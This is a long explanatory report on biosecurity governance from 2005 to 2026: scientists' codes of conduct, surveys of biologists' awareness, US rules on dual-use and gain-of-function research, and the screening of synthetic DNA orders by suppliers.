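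The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Statement on Biosecurity* (2005) is dated 7 November, a month before the treaty's members met to conclude their talks on codes. Its five principles are:

- **Awareness.** Scientists should consider the harm that others could foreseeably do with their work, and should refuse research that has "only harmful consequences for humankind".
- **Safety and security.** Those who handle dangerous organisms or toxins should use good, safe and secure laboratory procedures.
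- **Education and information.** Scientists should know the laws against misuse and teach them.
- **Accountability.** Anyone who learns of a violation of the Convention should tell the appropriate people or authorities.
- **Oversight.** People who supervise research, or judge projects and papers, should promote the principles and set an example.

Most of this is good advice, but the strictest rule is also the easiest to satisfy, because hardly any research has only harmful consequences. A scientist who makes a virus more contagious can honestly say that the results might help someone design a vaccine, and even the Soviet Union's Biopreparat worked on cures. The difficult cases are experiments with both a real benefit and a real danger. For those, the statement offers only the advice to think about the consequences, with no way to decide.

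The duty to report is more useful, because colleagues who notice a violation may then report it. It works best in a country where the authorities want to know about violations. In the Soviet Union in 1980, the state ran the weapons programme itself, so a biologist who followed the duty would have had to report the programme to the authorities responsible for it.

The academies also misquoted Article I, leaving out "protective" from the purposes it permits. The omission was probably a slip, but much defence research is legal because of that word.

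By van der Bruggen's count, 69 academies endorsed the statement, including those of the United States, Russia, China and Cuba. The academies of Egypt and Israel also endorsed it, although neither country has joined the Convention. But an academy is mostly a society of distinguished researchers, and its endorsement does not commit every biologist in the country.

The statement sets no penalty for scientists who break its principles and creates no body to hear complaints. They may still lose a job or a grant, or go to prison, if their conduct also breaks an employer's rules, a funder's conditions or a criminal law. A code can therefore gain force when an employer, funder or government adopts it. The NIH's recombinant DNA rules had worked this way from the start.

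In a briefing paper for the University of Bradford, Rappert addressed confusion about the purpose of codes by arguing that a useful code has to guide people doing legitimate work that somebody else might misuse. A code for people who make biological weapons would make no sense, since the Convention bans those weapons completely. The people doing legitimate work are a much larger group, and most of them have no reason to think their work has anything to do with weapons.

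### Whether biologists had heard of any of this

Brian Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, and Malcolm Dando, a biologist turned arms control specialist at Bradford, asked them in about 25 seminars at British universities in 2004 and 2005, with some 600 participants. They later took the seminars abroad, and by about 2010 had held more than 100 in over a dozen countries.

Where possible, they asked to speak in a department's regular seminar series, so that the audience would include people with no special interest in weapons. They described a few contentious experiments, such as building a poliovirus from pieces of DNA ordered from a supplier, and asked whether scientists should have done the work, published it or submitted it for review beforehand.

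Rappert and Dando found little sign in the British seminars that participants knew the Convention or had followed the debate about dual-use research. Few seemed to think that biological weapons were a serious threat or that research like their own added to it. Participants often responded that publication does more good than harm, and that anyone determined to misuse biology would find a way regardless.

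This is good evidence of how biologists reasoned when someone raised the subject, but it does not give a percentage, because the seminars had no random sample or response rate. Participants also spoke in front of colleagues, who may have influenced what they said. The result is still persuasive because the two men met the same unfamiliarity in department after department, among scientists who were not hostile to the subject but had not come across it.

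One explanation was that universities taught little about biosecurity. In 2008 Giulio Mancini, of the Landau Network in Italy, and James Revill, of Bradford, examined 142 life science degree courses at 57 universities in 29 European countries. Three of the universities offered a module specifically on biosecurity, and all three modules were optional. A later survey of about 60 Japanese universities found a similar shortage.

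Mancini and Revill relied heavily on published course descriptions, which can omit a lecture inside a broader module. Their sample also can't represent every European university. But a few missed lectures would not change the finding much, because 54 universities had no dedicated module. Less than two years earlier, the 2006 Review Conference had urged members to promote this kind of teaching, so universities had had little time to redesign their degrees.

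The National Research Council, the research arm of the American science academies, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) ran the largest of these surveys. In 2007 they invited 10,000 AAAS members in the life sciences to answer questions about dual-use research, and 1,954, or about one in five, responded. The two organizations published the results in 2009 as *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*.

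About 15% of the respondents (260 people) said they had already changed how they worked because of worries about misuse. Some had avoided a project or collaboration, or had been more careful about what they discussed. Many also preferred oversight designed by scientists to new government rules, which is unsurprising because those rules might have applied to them.

The 15% figure is surprisingly high if Rappert and Dando were right about how little biologists knew. The low response rate may partly explain it, since people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. If nobody who ignored the invitation had changed anything, the true share among the 10,000 would be 2.6%. The real figure is probably between the two. Even 2.6% would mean that some scientists had given up or altered work without being ordered to, which the signatures on the pledges of the 1980s could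 not show.

Something other than a code or the Convention may have changed their minds. By 2007 American biologists had lived through the anthrax letters and the FBI investigation that followed. A 2002 law had also imposed registration and security checks on laboratories that kept the most dangerous pathogens. A scientist who had never read Article I may have dropped a project in those years because of worries about terrorists or paperwork.

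All these surveys predate the 2021 guidelines, so they cannot show whether awareness has improved since. More recently, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against experiments that make viruses more dangerous, assessed the academies' statement almost twenty years after it was issued. In *Do no harm, 1*, he praised it as clear and relevant but called it "virtually unknown to biologists". This is the impression of one man with an argument to make, but it agrees with what Rappert and Dando heard in 2005.

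Biologists' ignorance of the Convention does not prove that it had no effect. Ignorance is more damaging to codes of conduct, because a code can work only by influencing the judgement of people who know what it says. A locked freezer, by contrast, protects a pathogen even from a thief who has never heard of the lock's legal basis.

### Whether codes let governments off

One objection to the 2002 programme is that it asked scientists to make commitments so that governments could avoid making them. A government could describe its universities' codes of conduct in Geneva every year without accepting any new obligation. HSFK, a peace research institute in Frankfurt, was fairly positive about the 2006 Review Conference but noted that its programme covered only the problems that all members shared. Terrorism and careless laboratory work are problems of this kind, but comparing lecture courses could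 not show whether Russia had closed its weapons programme.

Defenders of codes reply that inspectors could never have watched every laboratory bench. More recently, the InterAcademy Partnership argued in a short article on biotechnology and AI that international agreements "cannot easily monitor the rapidly evolving global research landscape", so scientists and their institutions have to take responsibility through education and training.

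The protocol's negotiators never planned to monitor every laboratory. They were mainly concerned with secret state programmes, where a code would help little because the scientists' own government would be asking them to break it. A code is more likely to help a well-meaning researcher whom inspectors would never have visited and who hasn't noticed that her results could be dangerous.

Neither codes of conduct nor teaching is much use against a determined insider. The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 letters was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the Army's institute at Fort Detrick. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a panel of the National Research Council later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, he was an experienced scientist in a defence laboratory who would have known without being taught that mailing anthrax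 was wrong. Controls on who can handle pathogens, which Bolton also proposed, are a better answer to that kind of threat.

Unlike biologists, chemists have inspectors as well as a code. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had been inspecting factories for almost two decades when it commissioned The Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists in 2015. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *The Biological Weapons Convention should endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, major chemistry associations took up the guidelines and used them in professional training. That chemists got a code despite having inspections counts against a strict version of the claim that codes substituted for inspections. If the protocol had succeeded, biologists would probably have written codes anyway, perhaps later and with an established organisation to promote them.

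The lack of inspectors explains why the members turned to scientists, but the objection is still right that it does not explain why they asked so little of themselves. A government that cannot inspect every laboratory can still require every biology degree to cover the Convention, or make a code of conduct a condition of its grants, and neither would need international inspectors. The members could have agreed to do this, but they chose to "urge" and "encourage" one another.

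Resolution 1540 also gave governments a new duty to outlaw the making or possession of biological weapons by private groups, which covered much of what Bolton had wanted in national criminal law. The Security Council imposed this duty while governments at the yearly meetings were still exchanging experience.

### The Tianjin guidelines

China revived the idea of an international code. In 2016 it and Pakistan submitted a model code for biologists, drafted by scholars at Tianjin University, to the Review Conference. From January 2021 the scholars reworked it with the InterAcademy Partnership and an American research centre, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They also stayed in close touch with the Chinese foreign ministry and the US State Department, according to the Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*.

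The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* acknowledges that an office of the US State Department supported the team's work. The team and its partners held two online workshops that spring, with more than 20 participants from 15 countries.

The result was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021), a set of ten short guidelines. Much of the content is close to the academies' statement of 2005, including the principles that scientists should use biology for peaceful purposes, know the laws and norms against biological weapons, and train others. The newer guidelines cover more stages of research, from managing the work to publishing the findings, as well as respect for research participants, public engagement and international cooperation.

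The 2005 statement placed almost every duty on individual scientists and their supervisors. The clearest addition in the Tianjin guidelines is to give responsibility to research organisations, funders and regulators as well, which can refuse money or permission. This makes more sense than leaving a junior researcher to object alone to her professor's experiment.

The guidelines are still voluntary. The drafters encourage scientists, institutions and governments to "incorporate elements" of them into their own rules, so an institution can choose which parts to adopt. Only an employer, funder or government that has made the guidelines binding can penalize someone for violating them. The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed them on 7 July 2021, and the International Union of Biochemistry and Molecular Biology sent them to its members, but distribution is weak evidence of how many laboratories changed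 their rules.

The drafters also wanted the Convention's members to endorse the guidelines, hoping for the kind of official backing that The Hague guidelines had. Countries including Pakistan, Brazil, Russia, the Philippines and Cuba spoke in favour, by Tianjin University's account. But China had introduced the guidelines during a quarrel with the United States over biosecurity and the origins of Covid-19, as Amber Wang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. An endorsement had broad support at the 2022 Review Conference, according to CBW Events, and negotiators removed it while seeking consensus. *What's Next?*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists the endorsement among several ambitious proposals that delegates dropped or weakened.

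### The sentence the United States wanted to delete

The guidelines reappeared in the draft report of the Working Group, which members set up in 2022 to propose ways to strengthen the Convention. In an earlier version of the draft, the group would "endorse" the guidelines, but by August 2026 it would only "acknowledge" them.

On 17 August, the first day of that month's session in Geneva, the United States proposed deleting the whole sentence. Russia objected. Iran suggested that the group only "take note" of the guidelines. China replied that it had already given up "endorse" and would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". CBW Events, which reported the exchange, gives no American reason for the proposal.

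The guidelines' content is unlikely to be the reason. They create no international body, reveal no defence secrets and require no company to accept inspections, so the main American objections to the protocol do not apply. They are also close to what Bush had asked for in 2001, and the State Department had supported the American share of the drafting. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that Washington disliked giving official recognition to a text named after a Chinese city, or that a new administration was less interested in such guidelines than the one in office in 2021.

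The choice of verb would make little difference in a laboratory, since the guidelines would be voluntary even if endorsed. A ministry or university deciding whether to adopt them might care more, because an endorsement would let it cite official backing from the treaty's members. CBW Events reported no agreement on the sentence by the end of the session, and the Working Group has one more week of talks, from 7 to 11 December, to finish its report.

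## Review of dangerous experiments before funding and publication, 2001 to 2026

A code of conduct leaves scientists to judge their own experiments, but from 2002 the US government added outside oversight. It first tightened control over who could keep the most dangerous organisms, then reviewed some experiments before funding them, and in July 2026 banned federal funding for a class of experiments.

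### The anthrax letters and two alarming papers

The anthrax letters sent to news organisations and two US senators in autumn 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The spores came from a strain that American defence laboratories used to test vaccines, so investigators soon suspected a scientist.

The Patriot Act of October 2001 made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent or toxin of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. The wording is close to Article I of the Convention, with "bona fide research" added to the permitted purposes. The law applied to individuals a rule written for states, which makes it one of the most direct ways the treaty affects working biologists.

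The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 required laboratories to register if they kept any of the pathogens on a government list, known as select agents. Previously, they had to register only before shipping or receiving them. The FBI now also checked everyone with access. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that the detailed rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each of them between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. Laboratories also needed the government's permission to give a listed organism resistance to a useful drug or to make DNA with genes for the deadliest toxins. In his 1974 letter, Paul Berg had asked for a pause on very similar work, though out of fear of accidents.

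Neither law would have stopped the two experiments that worried people most. In early 2001, Australian scientists trying to make pest mice infertile reported that a mousepox virus they had altered killed many mice despite vaccination. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox. In July 2002, a team in New York State reported that it had built a working poliovirus from DNA ordered by post. Neither virus was a select agent, and both teams were doing legitimate work. The danger was that a reader might misuse the results, which a list of who holds which germ can't prevent.

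### The Fink report and the advisory board

In October 2003 a committee of the National Research Council proposed a way to catch such experiments earlier. Its chairman was Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, and its report was called *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. It named seven classes of experiment that deserved discussion before anyone did them or published them, namely those that would:

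- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful;
- help a pathogen spread;
- change which species it infects;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- make an agent or toxin usable as a weapon.

A scientist planning such an experiment would first take it to her institution's biosafety committee, which would send hard cases to a national committee at the NIH. Journal editors would review the work again before publication. Some editors had already agreed in February 2003 to occasionally change or refuse a paper whose potential harm outweighed its benefits. A new national board would advise everyone involved.

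Fink's committee wanted scientists to run most of the review themselves, without a new law, through committees already set up under the NIH's 1976 recombinant DNA rules. Review for misuse therefore grew out of accident prevention, and the reason given in the report's title was terrorism. Both points weaken the claim that biologists adopted review because the treaty had no inspectors.

The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2004, but the board could only advise. In 2005 it reviewed papers on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and recommended publishing them. In 2007 it proposed a review system for all federally funded biology. The government did not turn the proposal into rules until 2012, during a public row over bird flu.

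### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1, a bird flu that seldom infects people, had killed about 60% of patients with confirmed infections by 2011, but it did not pass easily from person to person. That year two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

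Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the advisory board to read both. In December the government announced that the board had advised publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, Fouchier and Kawaoka among them, announced a voluntary 60-day pause. In February the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, many of them flu specialists, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the board considered revised versions and reversed its advice, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had made him apply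 for an export licence for the manuscript. The pause lasted a year, until January 2013 according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

The board had some decent reasons to change its mind. The revised papers made clearer that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. Health officials abroad wanted to know which genetic changes to look for in wild birds. American officials had also failed to find a lawful way to send the full papers only to people who needed them, so cutting the details from the published versions would have kept those details from everyone.

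Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH had paid for the research, defended it more broadly in 2012, arguing that the benefits outweighed the risks because "it is more likely that a pandemic would occur in nature". Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, replies that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments, and that such work cannot predict the next pandemic, which turned out to be a coronavirus. The coronavirus example is weak, since a flu pandemic can still happen. His objection about timing is much stronger, because even if Fauci was right about natural pandemics, the NIH had paid for the viruses without a formal review of whether anyone should make them.

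By the time the board saw the manuscripts, researchers had made the viruses and described one of them at a conference. Review at publication comes too late to address the risk of an accident and does little to reduce the risk of misuse. This is the best argument for moving the decision to the funding stage, as the American rules then did.

### The American rules from 2012 to 2024

The first policy came out on 29 March 2012, as the board was meeting to reconsider the papers. Federal agencies had to search their grants for risky work with 15 listed pathogens and toxins. If milder measures failed, they could classify the research or stop funding it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012). Further rules for H5N1 grants followed in 2013. *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013) called them a direct response to the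 bird flu controversy.

| Measure | What it covers | Who decides | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of March 2012 | Federally funded work with 15 agents that could have one of seven harmful outcomes | The funding agency | Classification or loss of the grant |
| Policy of September 2014 | The same kind of work at institutions that take federal money for biology, whoever pays for the project | A committee at the institution, with the funding agency | Loss of federal funding |
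| Pause of October 2014 | New grants expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious | The government, with exceptions by agency heads | No new money; a request to stop current work |
| Framework of 2017 | Health department grants likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen | The funding agency, on advice from a department panel | Refusal of the grant, or conditions on it |
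| Policy of May 2024 | A longer list of agents, plus any pathogen altered to make a pandemic likelier | The scientist, the institution and the agency, with department review of the riskiest work | Loss of current or future funding |
| Order of May 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research and risky work abroad | Agency heads | Suspension; up to five years without grants |
| Policy of July 2026 | Any biological agent, judged by seven outcomes and their consequences | The agency, on advice from one national panel | Up to five years without grants, and possible fraud claims |

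"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, and the controversy is about research on pathogens that could start a pandemic.

Accidents prompted the 2014 pause. That summer the Centers for Disease Control found that dozens of its staff might have handled live anthrax by mistake and that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus.

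In December 2014 two American epidemiologists, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, put numbers on the accident risk. From past records they took a 0.2% chance per year that someone in a high-containment laboratory would catch the organism under study. They then assumed that a contagious flu caught this way had a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely:

0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

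Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that each laboratory would run a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% a year of starting a pandemic, so ten laboratories working for ten years would have a combined chance of about 1% to 10%. Fouchier answered that his staff had vaccines, antiviral drugs and quarantine rules, and calculated that an outbreak from his laboratory would happen less than once in 33 billion years. A figure like that comes from multiplying many small probabilities as if the safeguards failed independently, but one careless or frightened worker can get past several of them at once. Lipsitch and Inglesby's records came from laboratories that mostly took fewer precautions than Fouchier's, so their estimate may well be too high for his laboratory, but it is easier to believe than his.

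The 2017 framework ended the pause. Klotz and Koblentz considered its principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. In February 2022 the government asked the advisory board how well the rules were working (NSABB 2023). In its draft answer, the board proposed reviewing pathogens that kill only a small share of the people they infect, because Covid had shown how much damage such a virus can do (Zimmer and Mueller 2022).

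The 2024 policy merged the older rules and covered more experiments, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus for clarity but regretted how little the public would learn about the projects. COGR, an association of research universities, objected to the "substantial new burdens" on their staff. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump signed an order to replace it.

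### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The order of May 2025 suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research at least until a new policy was ready. PolicyRisk notes that agencies had to report any exceptions to the White House science office. The order allowed 120 days for writing the policy, but the work took more than fourteen months.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. It replaces the list of pathogens with a set of outcomes. Most of these restate Fink's classes, but the additions include making a host population more susceptible to a disease and recreating an extinct or eradicated organism. An experiment is in the prohibited category if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes and could seriously harm society. If it only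 "could potentially" have such a result, the government may still fund it after a review.

Suppose a virologist wants to know whether a flu strain from ducks could adapt to cattle. Changing the host range is one of the seven outcomes, so she has to proceed as follows:

1. She states in writing whether her project is prohibited, potentially dangerous or neither, and her university certifies the answer.
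2. If it is potentially dangerous, she and a university committee of at least five experts weigh its risks and benefits before she applies.
3. If an agency is interested, they write a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the work out of the prohibited category.
4. A single national panel reads the plan and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The agency then decides.
5. If the virus unexpectedly becomes more dangerous during the work, she stops at once and tells the agency within 24 hours.

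The first step is the hard one because the virologist must distinguish a "substantial risk" from a "non-trivial likelihood", the policy's phrase for a potential result, and the policy gives no number for either. Its opening section rules out dangerous work "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition includes an instruction to weigh the possible benefit for medicines and vaccines. Two honest committees could classify the duck virus differently. Lipsitch, who has long called for tighter rules, told reporters that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

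The penalties encourage scientists to be cautious. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous results, even unexpected ones, can lose her current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years, and so can her university. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the forms on which scientists answered "neither". Because the policy makes compliance a condition of payment, a university that knowingly files a false statement can be sued under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and gives a share to the whistleblower who brings the case.

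Negotiators tried to add declarations, random checks and penalties to the Convention before the United States rejected their text in 2001. The US government can impose these measures on its own biologists because it pays them and can take them to court. But the policy does nothing to reassure other governments about American defence work. Officials can ask for a faster review of projects "critical to national security", and the panel's public reports will leave out anything that might compromise national security. The policy mentions "international treaties" in general but does not name the Convention.

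In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented the policy as the first explicit ban on such research. It is the first to ban work described as dangerous gain-of-function research, but the NIH had already banned certain experiments outright in 1976.

Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concerns. A scientist may use software to design a dangerous virus but may not use federal money to make it. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology.

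### Whether the policy is in force

The new policy is partly in force. It has replaced the 2024 policy, and the ban on federal money is in effect, but the review meant to separate acceptable projects from prohibited ones depends on a panel and on instructions from each agency. Counting from 20 July, the agencies have until 18 October to set up the panel. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days for their instructions, until 17 November, and another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the expected date for the policy to take effect.

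Until both exist, the suspension of 2025 continues. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) tells scientists that every project flagged as potentially dangerous remains paused, and the agency's website still carried the same notice at the start of September. In practice, this is stricter than the policy itself, because scientists have nowhere to submit work that a panel might approve.

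### How much the reviews caught

Few projects went through the earlier system. The 2014 pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them resume. By early 2023, the panel created in 2017 had reviewed only three projects and had let Fouchier's and Kawaoka's flu work go ahead.

Three reviews in five years could mean that very little American research was dangerous, or that the dangerous projects never reached the panel. The panel saw only the projects that NIH staff referred to it. They did not refer a grant held by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York charity that was altering bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan, because nobody had shown that those viruses could infect people. They asked the charity to report at once if an altered virus grew much faster than the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to do so promptly, which the charity disputed. The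 case shows that a funder can decide a project needs no special review and then depend on the scientists to say when that has changed. It proves nothing about the pandemic's origin, because the viruses were only distant relatives of the one that causes Covid.

The count also excludes experiments that scientists dropped or redesigned before applying, which may be the larger effect. Nobody has good figures for these. The random audits in the new policy could at least show how often scientists fail to flag a project, if the panel carries them out and publishes the results.

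### Private money and other countries

The select agent laws bind everyone in the United States, but the gain-of-function rules apply through federal funding. A university that takes federal money for biology must now report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year. A company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar reviews, though refusing may count against it if it later wants a grant or contract. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law.

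In October 2022, scientists at Boston University described a hybrid of two strains of the Covid virus. The NIH's infectious disease institute, which funded other work there, said the university should have told it about the plan. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and that its own safety committee and the city's health authorities had approved them. Under the 2026 policy, the university would probably have to report such a project, but a private company without federal money would not.

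In testimony to the Senate, Wolinetz (2024) called the American system "arguably" the most rigorous in the world. It has the most detailed rules for dual-use research, but other systems have a wider scope. Canada licenses laboratories that handle most human pathogens, regardless of who funds the work, and expects research institutions to plan for misuse as well as accidents. Britain's main funders have asked applicants since 2005 whether someone could misuse their results, and leave most of the judgement to the applicants and their reviewers. The Dutch government improvised when it used export law against Fouchier's manuscript.

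Israel never signed the Convention, but a 2008 law requires its institutions to get approval for research on listed disease agents. The idea came from a committee of the country's science academy and National Security Council, whose report had almost the same title as the Fink report. Review of dangerous research thus came to Israel through American worries about terrorism rather than a treaty obligation.

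### Whether review slows useful research

Microbiologists have objected each time the rules were tightened. The American Society for Microbiology warned in July 2026 that the new policy's categories are so broad that stopping the work they cover would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, CIDRAP reported. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather the government spent money on safer facilities and training. Such spending would reduce accidents, but it wouldn't stop someone from misusing a published result.

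The best evidence on cost comes from a 2010 study by Dias, Casman and colleagues, which compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. More scientists entered the field and published more papers after the laws, so the laws did not drive people away overall. But each paper cost two to five times as much in research money. Security probably accounts for part of the increase. A sudden increase in biodefence funding, much of it for buildings and equipment, could also have raised the cost per paper.

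The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, replies in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the policy is not meant to impede basic or applied research, or its publication. The older record gives this assurance some support, since the earlier system reviewed three projects in five years and can't have slowed virology much. A 90-day review is also a modest delay for a project that may run for five years, particularly if a mistake could start a pandemic. Lipsitch has long argued that many questions about dangerous viruses can be answered with safer experiments, and a review is a good time to consider them.

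This reply works for a narrow, quick review, but the American system has not been narrow or quick since 2025. That summer, the NIH suspended dozens of studies, some of them on tuberculosis, before any independent panel had looked at them. A scientist whose project the agency flagged in June 2025 was still waiting in September 2026 for the rules needed to judge it.

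## Screening of DNA orders and research biologists agreed not to do, 2009 to 2026

American rules on dangerous experiments apply mostly to federally funded research, so a privately funded company can avoid them. Avoiding the firms that make DNA is harder, because most biologists buy the genes they work with. Since 2009, several of the largest suppliers have promised to check what they sell and who is buying it.

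### What a DNA supplier checks

A customer sends a supplier a genetic sequence as text, and the supplier's machines build the molecule. Someone could therefore obtain a virus's genetic material without access to the virus, even if laboratories keep their samples locked up.

Suppose a vaccine researcher orders a gene from a dangerous virus. A careful supplier proceeds as follows:

1. It confirms who she is, as it does for every customer.
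2. Software compares her sequence with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, a member of staff checks that she works for a real institution and has a legitimate use for the gene.
4. The supplier ships the order or refuses it, reports it if it looks suspicious, and keeps a record.

Governments, industry and standards bodies largely agree on this approach in their recent guidance, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. Nucleic acids are DNA and the closely related molecule RNA.

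The third step is necessary because the same gene could go into a vaccine or a weapon. The supplier is better placed than a weapons inspector to find out which, because it withholds the DNA until the customer has answered its questions.

### How the companies came to agree

Blue Heron Biotech, an American DNA supplier, was one of the first companies to screen orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it tested software that compared orders with the genomes of select agents (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In June 2006 a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA for delivery to a house in London. Scientists had helped him choose a harmless sequence. Blue Heron and six other suppliers formed an industry group that summer.

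The group wanted to prevent misuse, but it also wanted to avoid badly written laws. In 2004 Congress had outlawed making the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so loosely that it might have covered the different virus used in the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that they could become accomplices to a crime by filling an ordinary order.

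That group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Two rival proposals for screening orders followed in 2009. An association of German suppliers wanted human experts to examine the closest match for each order, which was thorough but expensive at a time when the price of DNA was falling. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster automatic comparison with a list of worrying sequences. They withdrew the plan within months, after critics called it weaker than what many firms already did.

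On 19 November 2009, GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In their announcement, ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, they promised to screen the complete sequence of every synthetic gene order. According to SynBioBeta's *Bioeconomy Policy*, they also promised to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to verified laboratories doing legitimate research, and never to resellers. The trade magazine GEN reported that the five companies made 80% of all synthesised genes.

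The companies screened orders because they feared terrorism, bad publicity and clumsy regulation. None of these fears depended on the Convention's lack of inspectors, so this history gives little support to the claim that screening was a substitute for verification.

The consortium also has a verification gap. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) reports that a company must show it can screen when it joins, but the consortium does not require another test afterwards. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a supplier that screens, considers the arrangement useful but inadequate because it depends on companies to police themselves.

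### Why one careless supplier matters

Anyone with a computer can copy a published DNA sequence, but someone still has to make the molecule. In 2001 the American negotiator Donald Mahley objected that biology had too many relevant sites for inspectors to visit. There are far fewer DNA suppliers than laboratories, and one supplier's checks can cover thousands of customers.

The advantage shrinks quickly if a few suppliers don't take part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight of ten suppliers screen and that each of the eight stops 90% of dangerous orders. Together they would stop 72% of dangerous orders from buyers who choose a supplier at random (80% of 90%), but none from a buyer who knows which two don't screen and orders from them. An estimate that most of the market screens is therefore reassuring only if dangerous buyers don't know which suppliers skip screening.

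*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out goals for 2030 from Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. The second goal is sensible, but it conflicts with accountability, because a regulator who published every company's test results would show bad actors which suppliers to try.

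Competition also works against careful suppliers, because some companies save money by not screening (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of only £0.95 for checking the legitimacy of a customer who orders a gene-length sequence. But a careful supplier also delays some orders and turns away others, and may lose that business to less careful rivals. Suppliers like Gammack's have therefore asked Congress to regulate them, which would remove their rivals' advantage.

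Screening can also fail at companies that do it. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed test orders with the FBI's approval, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped material that the group thought they should have stopped. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 used computer tests to show that screening software could miss some AI-redesigned proteins, and screening companies released fixes before the study appeared, according to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times.

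### What the law requires

The United States issued the first national guidance on screening in 2010, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. It was voluntary, as was its replacement, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which added advice for everyone who buys or handles synthetic nucleic acids.

In April 2024 the White House issued rules under which laboratories with federal grants for biology would have to buy from suppliers that screened DNA orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that suppliers would at first have had to check sequences of 200 letters or more, and from October 2026 those of 50 or more. President Trump's order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace these rules within 90 days, but they took eighteen months.

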